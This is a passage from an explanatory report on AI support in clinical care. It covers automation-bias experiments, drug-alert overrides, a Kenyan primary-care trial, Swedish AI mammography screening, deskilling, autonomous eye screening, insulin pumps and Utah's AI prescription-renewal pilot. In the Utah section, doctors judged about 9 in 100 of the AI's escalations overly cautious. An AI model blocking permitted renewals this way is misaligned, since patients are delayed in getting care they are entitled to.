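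Jabbour and colleagues tested the second goal in a 2023 *JAMA* study. It involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Each assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that there were nine cases, and that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations while 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanation was a heatmap, which used colour to mark the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

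Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 points with it. The researchers also trained some models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not reverse the loss, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. A doctor who sees a red patch over the bones may not realise that the model has detected the patient's age and is using it to predict pneumonia.

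These were image models from before the current generation, and a heatmap is a rather crude explanation. The results from Chanda and colleagues are more troubling because they involve sources that a doctor can read, which ought to work better. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians accepted the correction in 77% of cases if they thought at least one source supported it, and in 34% if they did not. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 35% (8 of 23) if they thought one did.

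Physicians had good reason to trust answers that seemed supported. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported the model's answer, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they did not. But physicians were also more likely to trust a wrong answer if they thought a source supported it. Because they judged the support themselves, some may have rated a source as supportive because they already found the answer convincing. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that adding a citation causes doctors to accept wrong answers, but it also gives no reason to assume that citations prevent this.

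Explanations may also help some people more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. The less experienced radiologists benefited more from the heatmaps, but according to the article's full title, AI can "make the error more persuasive".

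A more promising approach is to tell physicians how likely the advice is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 successor to Qazi's trial, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating from the ratings of three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

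This is a real gain, and the software is recent. But the researchers planted the errors, and planted errors may be easier for a second model to catch than those models make naturally. If all the models make the same mistake about a drug, the light will be green. The trial also tested both cues together, so a hospital that copies only the much cheaper one, the general accuracy figure, may get little benefit.

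### Ignoring advice

Drug interaction alerts are much older than language models, and doctors often override them. When a doctor orders a drug, the records system checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and sometimes test results, and interrupts the doctor if it finds a conflict. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

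Most such systems apply simple rules, which is why so many of their alerts are useless. A rule for Baxfendy might warn about any other drug that raises potassium. Because the rule can't detect what the doctor already knows, it would interrupt a doctor who had overlooked the second drug, but also one who had prescribed both on purpose, chosen the lower dose and ordered a blood test for the following week. It might interrupt the second doctor again at every renewal.

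If one alert in 20 reveals a danger the doctor had missed, a doctor with perfect judgment would override 95% of alerts. A doctor who dismissed 95% of them at random, without reading any, would have the same override rate. Even the first doctor may start dismissing alerts unread, because people get into that habit when 19 of every 20 alerts are pointless. This is usually called *alert fatigue*.

Judging whether an override was appropriate requires reviewing the patient's case. Nanji and colleagues did this in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Prescribers overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and alerts about dosing for patients with poor kidney function at nearly the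 same rate (about 77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides.

A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the allergy and kidney alerts alike. It should probably instead switch off many of the allergy alerts, which may repeat old or doubtful entries in the record, and find out why doctors were ignoring the kidney alerts.

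### When good advice adds little

Doctors who consult an AI model may gain little from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine to use either GPT-4 with their usual references or those references alone. The trial ran in late 2023, and participants had an hour for up to six written cases, according to ConsultantLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians using only their usual references.

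The physicians therefore had access to better answers than their own but mostly did not benefit from them. Some may have asked the model narrow questions, as they would a search engine, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. Others may have read the right diagnosis and preferred their own. The second explanation is more worrying because better training in writing prompts would not fix it.

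Also in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues reached a similar result across many fields in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at a task, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. Adding a person tended to make the results worse if the AI was better.

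Nearly all of those experiments predate current language models, and doctors' results look better in the newer medical trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a later trial by Goh's group on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also reports a meta-analysis in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without, though the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

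The early finding that doctors gain nothing from a language model now seems out of date, but the finding that they add little to it has held up so far. That second finding doesn't justify removing the doctor, because the experiments used written cases, in which the writer had already selected the facts that matter. In a clinic, somebody has to ask about the new medicine, feel the abdomen and notice that the patient is not telling the whole story. None of these experiments measures how the model's score changes when that work is done badly or not at all.

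### Advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested language-model advice in the care of real patients. Most of its patients see *clinical officers*, who train for three years and often work without a senior colleague to consult. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the record as the officer fills it in and returns comments automatically. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model and took part in the first study, describes the tool as a safety net that activates only when there might be an error.

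*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. If this held for all of Penda's patients, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000. Every surveyed clinician who had used the tool said it improved their care. The results depended on fitting the tool into the way clinicians already worked and actively encouraging them to use it.

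Reducing errors in the record may not make patients healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult (using GPT-4o). Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%).

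After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the result reversed, and the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The reversal is plausible because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. But the uncertainty range extended from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. A large effect on short-term treatment failure is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

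Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate in the AI group. Some of this difference may reflect better writing rather than better care, since the tool responds to what the officer types.

The trial also provides some of the best recent evidence about prescribing, and most of it shows no difference:

- Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group.
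- Among patients for whom an antibiotic was appropriate, reviewers found poor or unsafe prescriptions for 5 of 29 in the AI group and 14 of 48 in the other. These numbers are too small to settle anything.
- Among patients who received malaria drugs, 6 of 30 in the AI group had no positive malaria test, compared with 7 of 29.
- Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23 of 132 in the AI group started treatment, compared with 36 of 153. This difference could also be chance.
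- Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, while the language model cost about 4 cents per patient.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for a fever may be too ingrained for an on-screen comment to change. Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, which it used for the most serious problems, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Yet clinical officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the allergy alerts, most of this advice seems to have deserved more attention than it got.

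Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She says she would have sent the child home on any other day, but after the tool checked her work she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show that the tool works, but it illustrates why a two-week trial might miss some of the benefit, since a child with an undetected heart defect may seem well two weeks later. The trial was also too small to assess rarer outcomes. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

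### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest favourable evidence comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomised 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The choice of one or two readers was therefore automated, but radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back.

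Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*. Doctors diagnose these after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, or within two years. They are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards.

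Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without it (93 cancers). The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and they narrowly did so. Lund University's announcement says there were fewer missed cancers, which matches the count, but the difference could be due to chance.

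Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI helped detect more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms.

MASAI is compatible with the experiments on automation bias. Some radiologists in the trial may well have overlooked a cancer because the AI had not marked it, as the British readers did. The trial measured the net effect of the whole arrangement, and women did at least as well overall, but it can't show which part was responsible. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting alone may change how radiologists read, because a pile of high-risk mammograms contains more cancers than they are used to.

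### Why some advice works

The model's accuracy matters most, and the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured allow an estimate of its effect. Their physicians accepted 64% of the corrections they needed and gave up 35% of the right answers that the model disputed. At those rates, advice does more good than harm unless harmful disagreements are more than about 1.8 times as common as helpful ones (0.64 ÷ 0.35). In their study, helpful disagreements were more than three times as common as harmful ones. The physicians' response rates would not stay fixed, because people who find that a tool is nearly always right tend to check it less. A more accurate tool may therefore mislead them in a larger share of the few cases it gets wrong.

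This also affects how quickly the evidence ages. How much doctors benefit from a language model depends on how good the model is, so trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably understate what a doctor could gain today. Agweyu and colleagues say this about their own trial. The results of experiments with planted errors depend mainly on how people behave, and the trial with ChatGPT-5.1 suggests that unaided doctors are still vulnerable to such errors.

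Another difference is when the advice appears. A doctor who sees "1 mg" before thinking about the dose may look for reasons to agree with it. AuntMinnieEurope therefore reports a recommendation that radiologists read each image unaided and record their impression before they see the AI's. Managers can then see how often the software changed a decision and in which direction. It is less certain that this order protects against wrong advice. The physicians in Chanda's study and the experts who judged tumour cells all committed to an answer first, and both groups still abandoned right answers. Everett's trial found benefits with either order. Gommers told RSNA, the radiological society, in 2025 that researchers were still studying when to show the AI's information.

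*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, an older study of chest X-rays, tested a different kind of ordering. Either the AI or the physician went first, decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to the other. Accuracy was 87% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. When the AI went first, it could decide up to 79% of cases without the physician, which left far fewer cases in which bad advice could mislead them. This arrangement is automation with escalation, and it depends on how well the AI identifies uncertain cases.

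How often the software interrupts also seems to matter. In the eye-tracking study, reading took 25 seconds without marks on the image and 34 seconds with four or more. Drug alerts are an example of interruptions that are frequent and mostly useless. But a doctor who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to consult a tool that works only on request. AI Consult is designed to avoid both problems by checking every visit and commenting only when something looks wrong. For Baxfendy, that would mean no message when a doctor renews the drug with a recent normal potassium result, and a prominent one when the last test is a year old.

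### Loss of skill

All of these studies measure decisions made while the software is available. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when it is switched off. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study covered only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before and after its introduction.

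Before AI was introduced, experienced doctors performing colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. This drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter because missed adenomas can become cancer.

The study suggests, but can't establish, that doctors who grew used to the highlighting became worse at searching unaided. It compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. For example, the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the centres may have become busier, leaving less time for each examination. The study also had no comparison group of similar doctors who never received AI, whose detection rate could show what would have happened without it.

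Even if AI caused the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI, which would be easier to reverse. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test both groups unaided at regular intervals, including after the AI group had stopped using it for a while.

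A different concern is that doctors in training may never acquire the skill. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed a category, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. Residents can learn something from changing a category, but changing only their confidence reassures them without giving them much practice in reading mammograms.

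A clinic could protect some of this practice by having doctors work without AI on a share of ordinary cases, as well as on the cases the software escalates. This would take more time, and patients seen without AI might reasonably object if the software is known to find more disease.

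## Clinical decisions made by software

In most of the studies above, a clinician made the final decision. In the three cases here, software decides whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist, how much insulin a pump delivers in the next few minutes, and, in a Utah pilot, whether a patient gets another 90 days of tablets. Eye screening and insulin delivery have been in routine use for years. The Utah pilot is new and has been less automated than its publicity suggested.

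### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens the patient's sight. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients miss. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for the disease without a clinician interpreting the retinal images.

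A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both retinas, and the software prompts them to retake any pictures that are too poor. It then reports either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should repeat the test in 12 months. It does not choose a treatment or check for other eye diseases.

The software has more influence over care when the result is negative than when it is positive. A positive result works like a recommendation, because someone still has to make the appointment and a specialist will examine the eye. Nothing more happens for a year after a negative result, so it takes effect by itself.

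*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a test of the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Measured against an expert reading centre that used more detailed images, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 100 of them had the disease, the software would find 87, miss 13, and refer about 84 people who don't have it.

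No doctor looks at the photographs of the 13 cases the software misses. Retinopathy usually develops over years, so next year's test is another chance to detect it, although the same software may miss it in the same eye again.

For many patients, the realistic alternative to an AI examination is no examination. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months. When most referred patients go unexamined, an AI test that misses 13 cases in 100 still finds far more disease than referral does.

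In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, proposed a new payment category for software-based clinical services. The category would include AI that reads retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to take it for life. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which damages organs over years and can cause a dangerous build-up of acid within hours or days. Too much can lower glucose so far that the person loses consciousness. The amount needed changes throughout the day with food, exercise, illness and sleep.

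An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. In one widely used design, Tandem's Control-IQ, the standard settings work like this:

1. The sensor measures glucose under the skin every five minutes.
2. The program predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, taking into account the recent trend and the insulin still active in the body.
3. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL, the pump delivers insulin at the person's preset background rate. It delivers more above that range and less below it, and stops if the prediction falls below 70.
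4. If the prediction is above 180, the program can add a correction dose, at most once an hour, and gives only 60% of the dose it calculates.
5. Five minutes later a new reading arrives and the cycle starts again.

This is decision automation, and it fits CPT's Level III well. Nobody approves individual doses, and a clinician reviews weeks of data afterwards.

Several limits make automated insulin dosing tolerable. The program gives only part of a correction because it can soon add more after another glucose reading, but insulin cannot be removed from the body once delivered. The pump also has a maximum delivery rate, sounds an alarm when glucose is too low or too high, and returns to the preset rate if it loses the sensor's signal for long.

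Automated insulin delivery has improved glucose control in trials. In a 2019 trial with 168 people with type 1 diabetes, Brown and colleagues found that the time users spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% over six months, a gain of about two and a half hours a day. It stayed at 59% for people with a sensor and an ordinary pump. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva and colleagues (2025) studied 319 adults who used insulin. After 13 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, had fallen by 0.9 percentage points with automated delivery and by 0.3 without it. The trial was too short to show whether patients avoid the complications of diabetes, but lower glucose is known to reduce several of them.

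The patient still has plenty to do. Most systems work best if the user enters the carbohydrates in each meal before eating, because food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it. The pump then suggests a dose and the user confirms it, so mealtime dosing is augmentation even though dosing between meals is automated. Users also replace sensors and tubing, eat sugar when glucose is low, and check with a finger-prick when a reading doesn't match how they feel. If the tubing is blocked, the program can keep ordering more insulin without any of it reaching the body, and the user has to find the fault.

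### What Utah waived

Software that renews prescriptions gets much less feedback than software that controls an insulin pump using a glucose sensor. If the pump delivers slightly too much insulin, the next few readings show glucose falling, but if a program wrongly renews a blood-pressure tablet for 90 days, its maker may hear nothing until the patient asks for more.

Utah agreed to test AI prescription renewals with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state rules for a company testing AI, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the pilot as the first state-approved program in the country to let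 AI legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

Software has no medical licence, so authorising a prescription renewal would normally be unlawful. Utah's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for this as long as the company keeps to the terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 despite being titled a draft.

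The promise also protects the doctor named on the prescription, if the doctor's only role is to be named and they have no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases of the pilot, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who has never seen it.

Patients keep their right to sue, and privacy law still applies. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Either the Office or Doctronic could end it at any time.

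Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. FDA had earlier called the matter outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which summarised reporting by Politico. That position is hard to reconcile with FDA's own guidance on clinical software. A program that authorises a drug without a professional reviewing the basis for the decision would seem to fail the third and fourth criteria for exemption, which would make it a device. A former chief counsel of FDA told Politico that the agency might leave the matter to the states or step in later.

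### Which drugs, and which questions

Published counts of eligible drugs differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports 190, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191. The list attached to the signed agreement has 192 numbered entries, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford commentary, also gives 192. The list in use may be slightly shorter, because clinical experts working with the state had several riskier drugs removed before the launch.

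The entries range from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and drugs that prevent blood clots. They include spironolactone but not Baxfendy. Spironolactone is a much older drug that blocks the action of aldosterone and can also raise potassium.

Doctronic may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The state has also said the AI will not handle addictive substances, although the agreement's list includes a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming.

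A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service. Doctronic must disclose that the patient is dealing with AI, how it will use their data, and how to complain to the state.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. Doctronic looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. If it finds a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
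4. The AI asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, recent changes in health and any blood tests the drug requires.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either approves 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a note that AI produced it. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

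The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. But if the software cannot read the label or match the name, the agreement only requires it to display an apology and an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label would get an automated refusal and might run out of tablets without a doctor hearing of the request.

When Doctronic renews a prescription, it does not alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that telling that doctor is up to the patient, but the company does report renewals to Surescripts, where other record systems can find them.

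### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. Doctors continue to decide escalated cases throughout.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Degree of influence for renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Augmentation |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Automation |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Automation |

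The agreement counts patients across all types of drug and requires doctors to review every decision in phase two. Becker's Hospital Review instead reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more checks before anything became automatic. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, but in April 2026 the state still described clinicians as reviewing phase-two prescriptions soon after they were issued.

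The agreement requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum results for moving to the next phase.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* give them as percentages of percentages, which are easier to follow as counts per 100 requests:

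| Outcome | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First doctor agreed | 66 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 4 |
| Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| **AI escalated the request** | **28** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 19 |
| Doctor thought it was overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals (66 of 72), and at least one doctor approved 97% (70 of 72). The higher figure is generous because a second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also checked the 66 that the first approved, they would probably have questioned a few of them.

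All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, which is a weak test of whether the AI asked the right questions. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the AI did not find out, the doctor would not have seen it in the history. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that a doctor who sees a recommendation to renew may search less carefully for reasons not to. The Office has started an independent review, which could address these problems by having outside doctors decide the same requests from full records without seeing the AI's answer.

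The results also come from augmentation, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal before the pharmacy received it. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in August, seven months after the launch, that doctors were still "in the loop". Headlines in January had described AI renewing prescriptions without physicians.

Doctors disagreed with the AI on about 11 in 100 requests, mostly because it had been too cautious. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But with a lower threshold for approval, the system would probably also approve some of the 19 requests that deserved a doctor's attention, and the published results don't show how many.

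Agreement with doctors is a limited measure of success because it does not show whether patients take their medicines more regularly or stay healthier. Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care visits, and the company's founders co-wrote the study. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, acknowledges that the state had no robust evidence of benefits yet, though it lists some anecdotal benefits, including service in several languages and at any hour.

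### What zero serious incidents can rule out

According to the same status report, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. This is more reassuring if there were many renewals than if there were few.

Suppose each renewal has the same small chance *p* of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

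(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if *n* renewals produce no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three".

| Renewals with no serious incident | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
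| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Fierce Healthcare calls the pilot's sample small but gives no number. Phase one was to cover the first 250 patients and was still under way in August, so the pilot had probably included no more than about 250 patients by then, unless the state had extended the phase. The number of renewals would be somewhat higher than the number of patients, because some patients renewed more than one drug.

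A clean record over 250 renewals could not rule out a serious incident rate of 1%. There is no reason to think the real rate is that high, but at 100,000 renewals a year it would mean 1,000 serious incidents. Even a clean record across the first two phases together, with one renewal for each of 1,250 patients, could not rule out a rate of 1 in 500.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every incident and connect it with the renewal. A patient whose potassium rises slowly may be hospitalized months later, and nobody there may think to tell Doctronic or the state. Because doctors approved each renewal first in phase one, the absence of reported incidents in that phase is evidence about the AI and the doctors together.

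Doctronic rated the severity of all the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed as between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the Office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only once the system was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose safely, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

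The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. It also invited the Board to look at the data and comment on future proposals. The Office and the Board have since set up a joint working group.

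The state's main argument is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't address the Board's concern about the phases in which no doctor sees the renewal first. For those later phases, the state relies on the AI's questions, its escalation rules and the evidence from phase one, which comes from a small sample and the company's own doctors.

But the Board's description of a renewal may be somewhat idealised. Doctronic's proposal argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. A program that asks about side effects every time could be more careful than a doctor working through a backlog of renewal requests. Nobody seems to have good data on how closely doctors review each renewal, so it is hard to say what standard the AI should have to beat.

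In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the Board to express concern and urged it to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and adherence to established standards of medical practice.

Other critics are more worried about what happens after the pilot. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, warned of "scope creep", where a company can significantly change a system after people have accepted it, with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Doctronic has already said it hopes to add drugs, perhaps including injectables for diabetes and weight loss. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a kind of licensing for clinical AI, with common standards for deciding when a system is ready for use with patients.

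### The dispute over full records

Critics also objected that the AI decides without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not reliably their blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's note to stop the drug.

If the 68-year-old patient from the earlier example were on spironolactone, the Surescripts check might well reveal the new drug that also raises potassium. But she would have to remember her last potassium test, five months ago, for the AI to take it into account.

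Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), from May, considered three options:

- **Require** the full record or, failing that, a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Encourage** patients to share their record or have the visit, and record their reasons if they decline.
- **Leave** the pilot as it was.

The Office recommended encouragement rather than a strict rule, noting that other renewals also happen without full records. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency supply of up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests. A strict rule would also exclude patients with no regular doctor, who may benefit most from the service. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

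The comparison is fair up to a point, but a pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The Office concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is the pilot's whole purpose.

The Office's other, much weaker argument is that full records would add little because the list of drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed list includes spironolactone, for which doctors routinely check potassium and kidney function, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose depends on blood tests. When doctors in the pilot held back approval, their requests included confirmatory laboratory results.

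The memorandum itself goes on to propose tests for drugs on the list. Patients on certain clot-preventing drugs would need current laboratory values on file before each release, and patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. For these drugs, the Office would in effect require the part of the record that matters most. It also proposed several other changes:

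- Doctronic should drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Before each refill of a clot-preventing drug, the AI should ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and escalate the case if any answer is yes.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that.
- Doctronic should remove a clause from its terms of service that disclaims liability for malpractice.

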